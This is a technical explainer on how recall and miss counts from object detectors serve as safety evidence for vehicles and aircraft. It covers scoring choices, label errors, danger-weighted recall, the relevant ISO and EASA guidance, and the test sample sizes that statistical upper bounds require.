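# Recall and false-negative counts as safety evidence for object detectors, and what sample sizes support

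## What the claim is and what the test measures

An object detector is a machine-learned model that takes an image or a laser scan and returns boxes around the objects it finds. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles, and robots use them to avoid people. Engineers have also proposed them for aircraft, such as for spotting signs beside a taxiway. Before a detector goes into a vehicle, its developers run it on images in which people have marked the objects, and they count how many of those objects it finds. The count is often used later as evidence for a safety claim, such as "this detector found 99.7% of pedestrians in the test set, so the braking system that relies on it is safe."

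The first half of that sentence is about a fixed set of images, and anyone who has the images can check it. The second half is difficult to infer from the first because it covers years of a braking system's use, on roads and in weather that may not appear in any of the images.

### Recall, misses and the score threshold

Each box has a class, such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a score, usually between 0 and 1. The score tends to be higher where an object is present. Developers choose a score threshold and discard every box that scores below it. The planner, the software that decides when the car brakes, receives only the remaining boxes.

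Ground truth is the set of objects that annotators marked in the test data. It can be incomplete because annotators sometimes overlook people. A scoring program pairs each accepted box with a marked object if the two overlap enough, though the matching rules differ between tests. A miss, or false negative, is a ground-truth object that no accepted box matches. A false alarm, or false positive, is an accepted box that matches no ground-truth object.

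Suppose annotators marked ten pedestrians in a handful of images. The detector returns eleven boxes above the threshold. Nine of them match pedestrians, one surrounds a signpost and one a shadow. Then:

recall = detected ground-truth objects / all ground-truth objects = 9/10 = 90%

miss rate = 1 − recall = 1/10 = 10%

The two false alarms affect neither recall nor the false-negative count. An eleventh pedestrian whom the annotators overlooked would not affect them either. If the detector also missed that person, recall would stay at 90%, but if it found them, the correct box would count as a false alarm.

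A recall of 99.7% can come from three misses among 1,000 pedestrians or 300 among 100,000, but the larger test is much stronger evidence.

### From the count to the claim

A recall figure becomes safety evidence only as part of an argument, which engineers write down as a safety case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use a common definition of a safety case: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. For a braking system, the argument starts from a hazard, such as the car hitting a pedestrian, and works down to what the detector must achieve, such as a minimum recall. Developers have to translate safety needs into quantities they can measure on a test set because, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, risk generally can't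 be measured directly on a model. One of their sample requirements is that a component identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, but it doesn't specify how many people the test must contain.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions developers intend the system for, such as road types, speeds, weather and light. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term only for the conditions of the machine-learned part, and calls the conditions of the whole system the operational domain.

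Five links connect the count to the claim, and the one nearest the data is the scoring of the test. Annotators must mark the right objects, and the matching rule must accept only boxes that the braking system could use. Labels alone can change the result substantially. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the measured errors of an unchanged model fell by a relative 30% when three specialists adjudicated the labels together instead of taking a majority vote. If the scoring is wrong, 0.3% is not the share of pedestrians that the detector missed even in the test.

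Next comes the step from the test set to the population that supplied it. The true miss rate is the long-run value in that population, and the measured rate only estimates it. It may seem odd to speak of chance here, because a detector that has stopped learning gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, resolves this by placing the chance in the inputs:

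probability of failure = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x, where Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs and 1(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. A test set is a sample of those inputs, so it can provide an upper bound on the true miss rate at a stated confidence level, but not the exact rate. If a detector misses 3 of 1,000 independently drawn pedestrians, its measured miss rate is 0.3%, but a true rate of 0.7% cannot be ruled out at 95% confidence. A developer who doesn't calculate the bound may be relying on a detector that misses more than twice as many pedestrians as the claim implies.

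The data must be representative because, by the same formula, the miss rate can change when the frequencies Pr(x) change, even if the model does not. EASA expects developers to verify that their data come from independent sampling "according to the right distribution", but acknowledges that reliable information about the distributions is hard to get. Hawkins and colleagues describe a medical case in which 93.6% of the patients in the data for a kidney-failure model were male, although doctors would use the model for both sexes. If the test data are unrepresentative, the bound may apply to a different population from the one the vehicle will encounter.

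Misses must also translate into harm in a known way. Otherwise, a detector with a low miss rate could be involved in more accidents than one with a higher rate. A car approaching a pedestrian records many frames, and missing one may matter little, while missing a long run of them can end in a collision. Units also matter in Pai's example, an aircraft emergency braking system adapted from earlier work. A camera looks for No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis, and software confirms a sign from a series of twelve images. The safety assessment allows loss of the alert at a rate of 1 in 1,000 flight hours. It allots 4 in 10,000 flights to missed signs, then halves that to 2 in 10,000, mainly because a flight meets two signs on average. This budget is fairly generous because pilots also watch for the signs themselves. A miss rate of 0.3% is fifteen times the budget, but the two can't be compared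 directly if the 0.3% refers to single images and the budget refers to failures over a whole approach.

Finally, even a sound test result applies only while operating conditions resemble those of the test. EASA lists sensor failures and shifts in operating conditions among the ways inputs from outside the operational design domain (ODD) can reach a model. It expects developers to monitor for these cases and to provide other functions that keep the system safe when they occur.

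*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), a paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, distinguishes doubts about a safety argument's context, its evidence and the inference connecting the two. Scoring and the statistical bound concern evidence. Representative data and operation depend on context, and translating misses into harm is an inference. More test images of the same kind therefore tighten the bound but don't strengthen the other four links.

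### Why misses dominate, and why false alarms still count

Safety arguments for braking and obstacle detection concentrate on misses because a planner that receives no bounding box for an obstacle will not brake for it, which makes a collision likely unless another sensor or a human notices the obstacle. A false alarm more often causes an unnecessary stop.

However, unnecessary stops limit how far developers can raise recall. A detector that put boxes everywhere would miss nobody, but it would be useless. In the ten-pedestrian example, a lower score threshold might add a box around the missed pedestrian and four more around shadows and signposts. Recall would rise to 100%, but false alarms would rise from two to six.

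Even a very low rate of false alarms adds up, because most of the frames a car's detector processes show roads with nobody in the way. At ten frames per second, the detector processes 36,000 frames an hour, so one false alarm per 100,000 frames means about one every three hours of driving. If each one triggered hard braking, following traffic would be at risk and many drivers would probably switch the system off.

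Stricter filtering removes wrong boxes but also some real cars, which the planner then never receives. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied detectors that find cars in laser scans, and discarded boxes that had low scores or on which several separately trained networks disagreed. Their performance target limits the average share of wrong boxes among the accepted boxes in a frame. They show that a filter can meet such a target by rejecting every box in most frames. With a limit of 10%, a filter that leaves accepted boxes in fewer than 10% of frames passes even if all of those boxes are wrong. Patel and Jung therefore also report the share of correct detections that survives the filter. Similarly, a recall figure needs to be accompanied by the false alarm rate at the same score threshold.

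How much worse a miss is than a false alarm depends on what the detector is used for. In Pai's aircraft example, the assessment assigns the same severity and the same limit of 1 in 1,000 flight hours to a lost alert and a malfunctioning alert. A malfunctioning alert presumably includes one raised when there is no sign.

### What standards and regulators ask for

The main reference for road vehicles is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise from insufficient specification or performance, while the ISO 26262 series covers hazards that arise from faults. A detector that runs as built but overlooks a pedestrian in the rain falls under ISO 21448.

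According to Patel and Jung, the standard uses an acceptance criterion, which represents the absence of unreasonable risk, and a validation target, a value that developers use to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion. Developers can derive limits for individual components, such as a detector, from the criterion. They must also evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions, which are specific conditions that set off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Rain and long distance are candidates, and a single recall figure for the whole test set does not show how the system responds to each condition. The standard's example of a statistical argument offers limited help because it assumes one environment and does not state what holds in another. The 2022 edition is still current, but ISO has marked it for revision and began studying a working draft of the next edition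 on 3 July 2026.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to the AI parts of a vehicle. It is a Publicly Available Specification, a step short of a full international standard. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications vary too widely and change too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Developers must therefore build an assurance argument for their own project that combines quantitative targets with qualitative reasoning. Patel and Jung note that ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developers of the surrounding system to be told if an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some of its inputs. This would apply to a detector that reaches 99.7% by day but falls short of its requirement at night. The first edition is still current but awaits revision. A planned successor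 series has begun with ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which covers definitions and concepts and entered the work programme on 7 October 2026.

Aviation guidance is more quantitative. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA expects performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure wherever the safety assessment is quantitative. The test data must not share any data points with the data used for training and tuning. Developers must also provide generalisation bounds, which limit the gap between the errors seen in development and those expected in operation, and add margins to their performance requirements to account for that gap. EASA says that for large neural networks, bounds calculated from model complexity are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data. Its interim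 alternative is a bound based on test results, which requires a large separate test set. The evidence therefore still depends largely on the count of misses. EASA also cautions that these errors are averages. For the time being, it does not accept machine learning in the most critical components.

The aviation texts are also changing. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a Proposed Issue 03, which adds advanced automation and further AI techniques. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still listed that issue as proposed. EASA is developing formal rules separately. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. A second proposal, which Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported as planned for 2026, is meant to add the framework to the rules for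 each aviation domain.

Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor the EASA paper gives a recall figure that every detector must reach. EASA leaves the acceptable levels to the applicant because they depend on the use. Pai finds that the available guidance does not make clear how a developer should derive a valid performance requirement for the detector from a safety target, such as 2 failures in 10,000 flights.

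## How a miss is counted, and which misses matter

A detector's miss count depends on which boxes the evaluator keeps, how closely a box must fit an object, and which objects the test includes. These choices can change recall by tens of percentage points, even when the detector and images stay the same.

### From raw boxes to a miss count

A detector usually returns many more boxes than there are objects, and most of these boxes have low scores. A score threshold removes the low-scoring boxes, but its value varies widely between studies. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) uses a threshold of 0.01 to test detectors on street images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.695 for a detector that finds the runway during landing.

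Several boxes often remain around one person, so the software removes duplicates, usually by non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box left. This can cause a miss when two pedestrians walk side by side and their boxes overlap heavily, because the software may delete one pedestrian's correct box as a duplicate.

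The scoring program then compares the remaining boxes with the ground truth, usually by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / area that they cover together

Suppose the annotated box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels further to the right. The boxes overlap in 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. The pedestrian counts as detected under the usual minimum IoU of 0.5. If the minimum is 0.7, the pedestrian counts as missed and the detector's box counts as a false alarm.

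The right minimum depends on what the system does with the box. Dario and colleagues chose 0.7 because the landing system calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image, so a loose box could make that position wrong. Zandi, Azami and colleagues (2026) argue in *ROD-Dataset* that for detectors meant to warn visually impaired pedestrians about obstacles, an imprecise box is a success because the user still gets the warning. Braking probably falls in between. A loose box shows that someone is there, but if the car estimates distance from the bottom edge of the box, it may place the pedestrian several metres too far away.

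Each box can match only one person, so if the detector returns a single box around two people, at least one of them is a miss. Feifel and colleagues normally match a box to the pedestrian it overlaps most, provided that the IoU exceeds 0.5. In a crowd, that may be someone at the back rather than the person in front. Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, instead assigns such a box to the clearly visible person and argues that the car will already be avoiding anyone hidden behind them, which is true only while the hidden person stays there.

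Most tests leave out some objects. On CityPersons, a widely used set of street images, researchers usually report results for a "reasonable" subset of pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. KITTI, an older driving dataset, has "don't care" regions in which annotators left objects unlabelled.

In the following invented scene, the score threshold and the removal of duplicates have already done their work, and the boxes are fixed.

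| Pedestrian | Height in pixels | Visible share | IoU with the detector's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 220 | 100% | 0.82 |
| B | 200 | 40% | no box |
| C | 120 | 100% | 0.74 |
| D | 110 | 100% | 0.61 |
| E | 90 | 100% | 0.78 |
| F | 80 | 70% | 0.55 |
| G | 60 | 100% | 0.72 |
| H | 30 | 100% | no box |

- All eight pedestrians, minimum IoU 0.5: recall = 6/8 = 75%
- All eight pedestrians, minimum IoU 0.7: recall = 4/8 = 50%
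- "Reasonable" subset, minimum IoU 0.5: recall = 6/6 = 100%

A developer could defend any of these rules, but the 100% figure leaves out the most worrying miss in the scene. Pedestrian B is close to the car and partly hidden, perhaps behind a parked van, and the visibility limit excludes B from the test.

### Buying recall with false alarms

Lowering a detector's score threshold raises recall but also produces more false alarms. Feifel and colleagues measured this trade-off in 44 pedestrian detectors they trained. For each one, they looked for the highest threshold at which it missed none of the 348 clearly visible pedestrians close to the car in the CityPersons validation images. For two detectors, the thresholds were 0.08 and 0.24. Seven of the 44 still missed a nearby pedestrian at a threshold of 0.01. The researchers also counted "ghost" boxes, which are false alarms with no clear relation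 to any pedestrian. The best detector produced 0.48 of these per image at its zero-miss threshold. At ten frames per second, that is almost five ghost boxes a second, so a car could not brake for each of them. Feifel and colleagues chose these thresholds after seeing the results, without the statistical guarantee that some other methods provide.

Developers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 score, as Dario and colleagues did:

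F1 = 2 × detected / (2 × detected + misses + false alarms)

A miss and a false alarm lower the F1 score by the same amount. If a miss is much more dangerous than a false alarm, the confidence threshold that gives the best F1 is probably too high.

Average precision, the most common measure for ranking detectors, has a related weakness. It summarises precision, the share of accepted boxes that are correct, over a range of thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. Zandi and colleagues tested six small detectors on 2,372 obstacles at a threshold of 0.25. YOLOv9t had the best average precision and a recall of 0.880, while YOLO12n had a recall of 0.889. Both recall figures are means over 25 classes of obstacle, so 25 fire hydrants count as much as 320 people. Counted by individual obstacle, YOLOv9t missed about 310 and YOLO12n about 283, so choosing by average precision would have meant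 about 27 more misses.

### Errors in the ground truth

Measured recall counts only the people annotators labeled, so it omits any misses among those they overlooked. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians, of whom the annotators marked 900. The detector finds 873 of those, so its measured recall is 97%. If it finds only 60 of the 100 unmarked pedestrians, its recall over all 1,000 is 933/1,000 = 93.3%. It therefore misses 6.7% of the pedestrians, more than twice the measured 3%.

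Pedestrians missing from the labels are probably harder to detect than labeled ones, because people who are small, in shadow or partly hidden are hard for both annotators and detectors to spot. A detector trained on labels with the same gaps may also have learned to treat such people as background. Recall measured only on labeled pedestrians is therefore likely to be too high.

The number of missed pedestrians depends heavily on which ones are counted. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had people search 1,497 KITTI images again, in which the original annotators had marked 896 pedestrians. The new annotators marked anyone who still had no box, and at least 11 people then judged each candidate. By default, the team counted only pedestrians who were at least 25 pixels tall and outside the "don't care" regions. On that count, the original annotators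 had overlooked 228 pedestrians and drawn badly fitting boxes around another 156. The number overlooked fell to 42 when the team raised the minimum height to 40 pixels and required stronger agreement among the judges, and rose to 683 when it removed the size and region limits but kept the default level of agreement.

Even the lowest of these counts is a problem for a claim of 99.7% recall. If annotators marked 896 pedestrians and overlooked 42, the test left out about 4.5% of the total. A detector that found 99.7% of the marked pedestrians would have found between 95.2% and 99.7% of all pedestrians, depending on how many of the other 42 it detected. Adding more images with the same quality of labelling would not narrow that range.

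The problem extends beyond pedestrians. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) asked experts to review samples from four datasets. They estimated that the original labels left out 41.5% of visible objects in KITTI (including objects in "don't care" regions) and 11.1% in Cityscapes, which supplied the images for CityPersons. For objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed, the additions came to only 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. Most omissions are therefore small or ambiguous objects, which may matter little at low speed but more on a fast road, where a car needs to detect people further away.

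Label errors can also make recall look too low. A correct detection can count as a miss if the annotated box is in the wrong place, and a label that marks no object counts as a miss when the detector rightly finds nothing there. In a manual check of 97 KITTI images, *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports 430 added boxes, 41 deleted ones and 494 adjusted ones. When Penquitt and colleagues scored existing detectors against their corrected labels, average recall rose in some cases and fell in others. For example, it rose from 51.6% to 63.1% for Grounding DINO on Cityscapes but fell from 82.2% to 36.9% for RT-DETR-L on KITTI. They suspect that detectors tuned on KITTI had adapted to its original labels. Differences in how annotators draw boxes probably contributed too, because this measure averages over IoU minimums as strict as 0.95.

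### Estimating what the annotators overlooked

A developer can estimate omissions by having two people label the same images without seeing each other's work. The method is the one ecologists use to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recapturing them:

estimated total = (marked by the first × marked by the second) / marked by both

Suppose one annotator marks 900 pedestrians, the other marks 800, and 750 are the same people. The estimated total is 900 × 800 / 750 = 960. Together the annotators marked 950, so both missed about 10 pedestrians. The first annotator missed about 60, including those 10.

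The formula assumes that the two annotators miss objects independently. But a pedestrian in deep shadow is hard for both to see, so they agree more often than the formula assumes and the estimate comes out too low. The formula also doesn't work if the second annotator can see the first one's marks. In both studies by Penquitt and colleagues, annotators added to earlier marks, which finds more objects but does not show how many are still unmarked. The team therefore needed a separate expert review, which found that the improved KITTI labels still left out 11.6% of visible objects.

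A second sensor can replace the second annotator. A laser scanner provides its own light, so darkness hides fewer people from it than from a camera, and the two sensors' misses should be closer to independent than two annotators' misses. Some misses will still coincide, because neither sensor can detect someone completely behind a van, and a distant pedestrian may cover only a few pixels and return only a few laser points.

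Using another detector to look for objects missing from the labels is cheaper, but it is weakest on the objects that matter most here. In the 2025 pedestrian study, one detector produced boxes for only 186 of 330 known label errors, and another for only 260. This kind of check cannot find a pedestrian whom both the annotators and the detectors miss.

### Counting only nearby pedestrians

Even with perfect labels, missing a pedestrian 10 metres in front of the car adds as much to a plain count of misses as missing one on a distant bench. Two detectors with equal recall could therefore pose very different risks.

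One remedy is to measure recall only within the distance the car needs to stop. For a car travelling at 30 km/h, Feifel and colleagues used:

distance = 2 m + 4 m + v²/(2μg) + v × t

Here v is the speed (8.33 m/s), μ the friction between tyres and road (0.3, for a slippery surface), g the acceleration due to gravity and t the processing time (0.4 seconds). The fixed terms are a 2-metre margin and the 4 metres from the car's rear axle to its front. With the braking and processing terms rounded up to 12 and 4 metres, the total is 22 metres. At that distance, an adult 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels tall in the Cityscapes images, so the "foreground" consists of clearly visible pedestrians at least 190 pixels tall.

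The 44 detectors came from 11 training runs for each of four network designs. For each design, the table gives the mean log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine levels between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image. The last column counts only ghost boxes as false alarms.

| Network design | "Reasonable" subset | Foreground | Foreground, ghost boxes only |
|---|---|---|---|
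| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

FPN-ResNet-50 is last on the usual subset but second in the foreground. Some of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, and the intervals for the top two designs in the last column overlap. The evidence is better that MDLA-UP-34 falls from second place to last, because its interval in that column doesn't overlap with any of the others. A developer who used the usual benchmark to choose between these designs could easily pick one that does worse on the pedestrians nearest the car.

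The foreground depends on height in pixels, so a child 1.1 metres tall would enter it only within about 14 metres, although the car needs 22 metres to stop. Feifel's later work avoids this by using measured distances, with limits of 24 metres for 30 km/h and 48 metres for 50 km/h. Both versions put heavily hidden pedestrians in separate groups, so a person stepping out from behind a parked car may be missing from the foreground result until it is too late to brake.

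### Weighting misses by danger

A distance limit also ignores movement. A car 20 metres away and approaching is more dangerous than one at the same distance that is driving off. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, therefore give each object a weight based on its distance d, the distance r at which it would pass the vehicle if both kept their present speed and direction, and the time t until that happens:

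κd = 1 − (d/Dmax)², κr = 1 − (r/Rmax)², κt = 1 − (t/Tmax)², with negative values set to 0

κ = 1 − (1 − κd)(1 − κr)(1 − κt)

Dmax, Rmax and Tmax are limits beyond which that factor adds nothing. If an object is moving away, κr and κt are 0. Safety-weighted recall is then:

RS = sum of κ′ over detected objects / sum of κ over all ground-truth objects

The weight κ comes from the ground truth, and κ′ from the detector's own estimates of position and speed.

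Suppose the limits are 30 metres for a car's current distance, 20 metres for its closest distance and 8 seconds for the time until it gets there. One car is 15 metres away and will pass within 5 metres in 2 seconds, so its weight is 0.999. Three others are 28 metres away and driving off, with weights of 0.129 each. A detector that misses any one of the four has a plain recall of 75%. If its position and speed estimates are accurate, its safety-weighted recall is 91% when it misses a car that is driving off, but only 28% when it misses the approaching one.

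Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested nine 3D detectors, two using cameras and seven using laser scans, on cars in 150 recorded sequences from the nuScenes driving dataset. For each of 1,500 combinations of the three limits, they ranked the detectors by a version of average precision that combines safety-weighted recall with a similarly weighted precision. nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres rather than by IoU, and the effect of the weights depended partly on the distance allowed. The ranking differed from the ranking by ordinary average precision in 567 of the 1,500 combinations when centres had to be within 0.5 metres, and in 1,425 when they had to be within 4 metres. The detector with the best ordinary average precision lost first place under some of these settings.

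Weighted scores also tend to be higher than ordinary ones, because distant objects, which are harder to detect, count for less. This is sometimes a fair correction. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020) describe a rural scene with two objects, one of them far away and irrelevant to safety. Every detector they tried had trouble finding the distant object, so the ordinary measures looked much worse than the safety score. But a weighted recall of 95% does not show an improvement over a plain recall of 90%.

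### Do the weights need their own evidence?

Weights depend on assumptions that someone has to justify. Ceccarelli and Montecchi assume constant speed and direction, so a car that is about to turn across the vehicle's path may get too little weight. Their numerator uses the detector's own estimates, so placing some cars closer than they are can partly offset missing another. A developer could also search the 1,500 combinations for one that favours a preferred detector.

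Different safety measures can also disagree. Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compared the weighted scores with a planning-based measure of how much a planned path changes when the planner receives the detector's boxes instead of the ground truth. Over 894 frames, the correlation between the two was only 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The highest correlation, 0.58, came when they deleted correct boxes and kept only scenes with at most four cars. When they deleted the box around the nearest car in one frame, safety-weighted recall fell from 0.998 to 0.720, but the planning measure improved slightly, from 3.67 to 3.31, where 0 is best.

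Plain recall also weights objects, since it gives each one a weight of 1, which is harder to defend than a weight based on distance and speed. Ceccarelli and Montecchi say that the limits should come from the application's requirements, such as how fast the car will drive. Fixing them before the test would remove the temptation to search for a combination that makes the detector look good. Developers can also check a measure against outcomes. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares a safety measure for 3D boxes with the collision rate in simulated driving, where the vehicle reacts to what the detector finds. Such a check is more convincing than an argument about geometry alone, although it depends on how realistic the simulator is.

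The reply justifies using weights alongside the plain count, but not in place of it. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a newer score covering both objects and lanes, acknowledges that the score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety because it evaluates only these two tasks, and does so offline. A score for single frames also doesn't distinguish one missed frame from a long run of them. Weighting complicates the statistics because the simplest bounds on a miss rate apply to whole misses, each counted once. A distance limit still counts each miss once, but it reduces the sample size. Of the 2,549 CityPersons pedestrians that Feifel and colleagues sorted into groups, only 348 were in the foreground.

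## What a number of misses says about the true miss rate

A detector that finds all 348 nearby pedestrians in the CityPersons validation images has a measured recall of 100%, but its true miss rate could still be almost 0.9%, or about one pedestrian in 117. This bound can be calculated from the number of objects and misses alone, provided three conditions hold. The objects must be independent draws from the population the claim is about, which objects in frames from a single recording are not. The developers must fix the detector, including its score threshold, before the test. They must also test it on images that were not used for training or tuning. If any of these conditions fails, the true miss rate may be well above the bound, and this cannot be seen from the count alone.

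### A test without misses

Let p be the true miss rate. The detector finds any one object with probability 1 − p, so for n independent objects:

chance of no misses = (1 − p)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 1%, a detector finds all of 100 pedestrians 37% of the time. A clean result on 100 pedestrians is therefore weak evidence against a 1% miss rate. With 299 pedestrians the chance falls just below 5%, and at that point 1% becomes hard to believe. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean result would have a chance of exactly 5%. Writing δ for that 5%:

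upper bound = 1 − δ^(1/n)

Solving for n gives the number of objects that a developer needs, without a single miss, to show that the miss rate is no higher than p:

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 0.1%, ln(0.05) is −2.9957 and ln(0.999) is −0.0010005, so n must be at least 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, and −ln(0.05) is almost 3, so the upper bound is roughly 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Drug researchers use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The rule errs on the safe side because 3/n is always slightly above the exact bound.

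| Limit on the miss rate | Objects needed, 95% confidence | Rule of three | Objects needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 | 46,050 |

Making the limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many objects, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more. Very strict limits therefore become impossible to test this way. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same rule to software allowed to fail once in a billion runs, which would need about three billion runs without a failure.

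Some well-known driving datasets are too small to support even a 0.1% limit. Patel and Jung apply the formula to wrong boxes and note that it applies equally to a target on missed objects. They divided the KITTI and nuScenes validation frames by condition, such as near and far distance, and used separate frames to choose a threshold and to test it. Every condition had enough frames to support a 1% limit, but none had enough for 0.1%, even when they counted each frame as independent. The required numbers of frames are also minimums, because they assume a perfect result.

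### When the detector misses some objects

A test with misses can still support a claim, but it needs more objects. For k misses, the upper bound is the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would have a chance of exactly 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · pᵢ(n) = δ, where pᵢ(n) = pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n objects the detector misses. The p that solves this equation is the exact upper bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound after the statisticians who introduced it in 1934. When k = 0, the equation reduces to the zero-miss formula. For other values of k, a computer has to solve it, and most statistics packages compute the bound as the 95th percentile of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution.

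For small miss rates, the bound is about 3.0/n with no misses, 4.7/n with one, 6.3/n with two and 7.8/n with three. To keep the bound within 0.1%, a developer needs 2,995 objects with no misses, about 4,740 with one, 6,290 with two or 7,750 with three. The first miss adds about 1,750 objects to the requirement, and each later miss adds somewhat fewer.

The same recall can therefore support very different claims. Take 99%:

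- 1 miss in 100 objects gives an upper bound of 4.7%.
- 10 misses in 1,000 give 1.7%.
- 100 misses in 10,000 give 1.2%.

With the smallest test, the detector's true miss rate might be almost five times the measured rate. At 99.7% recall, the upper bound on the miss rate falls from 0.77% with 1,000 pedestrians to 0.33% with 100,000.

The exact upper bound falls below the true miss rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is, a guarantee that many alternatives lack. Because misses come in whole numbers, the actual share is usually lower than 5%, which makes the bound somewhat cautious. Thulin (2013) calculated in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that the exact upper bound is, on average, about 1/(2n) further from the true rate than the best approximate bounds. For 3,000 objects, this is roughly 0.017 percentage points, which is trivial compared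 with a limit of 1% but a sixth of a limit of 0.1%.

### Intervals that are too narrow or too wide

Introductory statistics courses usually teach a simpler method, the Wald interval, which treats the measured rate as if it followed a normal distribution:

measured rate ± 1.96 × √(measured rate × (1 − measured rate) / n)

If a test records no misses, the measured miss rate is zero and the normal-approximation interval has zero width. The formula therefore puts the true miss rate at exactly zero, whether the test had five objects or five million. This happens because the method estimates the uncertainty from the measured rate, so a test with few misses by luck also appears more precise than it is. The normal curve is also symmetric, but when the number of misses is very low, the possible true miss rates lie mostly above the measured rate.

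*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a paper on estimating recall in document search, checks how often the Wald interval contains the true value. With samples of 20, intervals labelled 95% contained it only 85.1% of the time on average, and almost never when it was close to 0 or 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on testing language models, warns against normal approximations, such as the Wald interval, with fewer than a few hundred data points, but when misses are rare, even a few thousand can be too few.

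Suppose a detector misses one object in 3,000 and the limit on its miss rate is 0.1%. For a 95% upper bound alone, the normal formula uses a multiplier of 1.645 instead of 1.96. It gives a bound of 0.09%, so the detector passes. The exact bound is 0.16%, so the detector should fail. A detector whose true miss rate is exactly 0.1% has a 20% chance of missing at most one object in 3,000, so the normal formula would pass it 20% of the time instead of 5%.

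Some researchers use the Wilson interval, which is a large improvement on the Wald interval. In *How to Learn a Model Checker*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) chose a version of it for the false-negative rate of a classifier that predicts whether a machine can reach an unsafe state, because good classifiers have rates close to zero. But a safety claim normally needs a one-sided bound, and according to Thulin the one-sided Wilson interval performs very poorly. Thulin also notes that approximate intervals mostly go wrong near 0 and 1. Safety claims about misses concern only rates near 0, so the exact bound is the better choice for them.

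Hoeffding's inequality has the opposite weakness. It gives a valid bound for any number of samples, but a very loose one when misses are rare:

upper bound = measured rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The table compares the three methods, all as one-sided 95% upper bounds.

| Test result | Normal formula | Exact bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 misses in 2,995 | 0% | 0.10% | 2.24% |
| 1 miss in 100 | 2.6% | 4.7% | 13.2% |
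| 10 misses in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 100 misses in 10,000 | 1.16% | 1.18% | 2.22% |

Hoeffding's margin is the same whether the detector misses half of the objects or hardly any, even though the number of misses varies much less when misses are rare. The margin also shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. To show a miss rate below 0.1% with no misses, a developer using Hoeffding's inequality would need about 1.5 million objects instead of 2,995. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) describes the same problem in tests of language models and recommends the Chernoff bound, whose margin shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n when the true rate is near zero.

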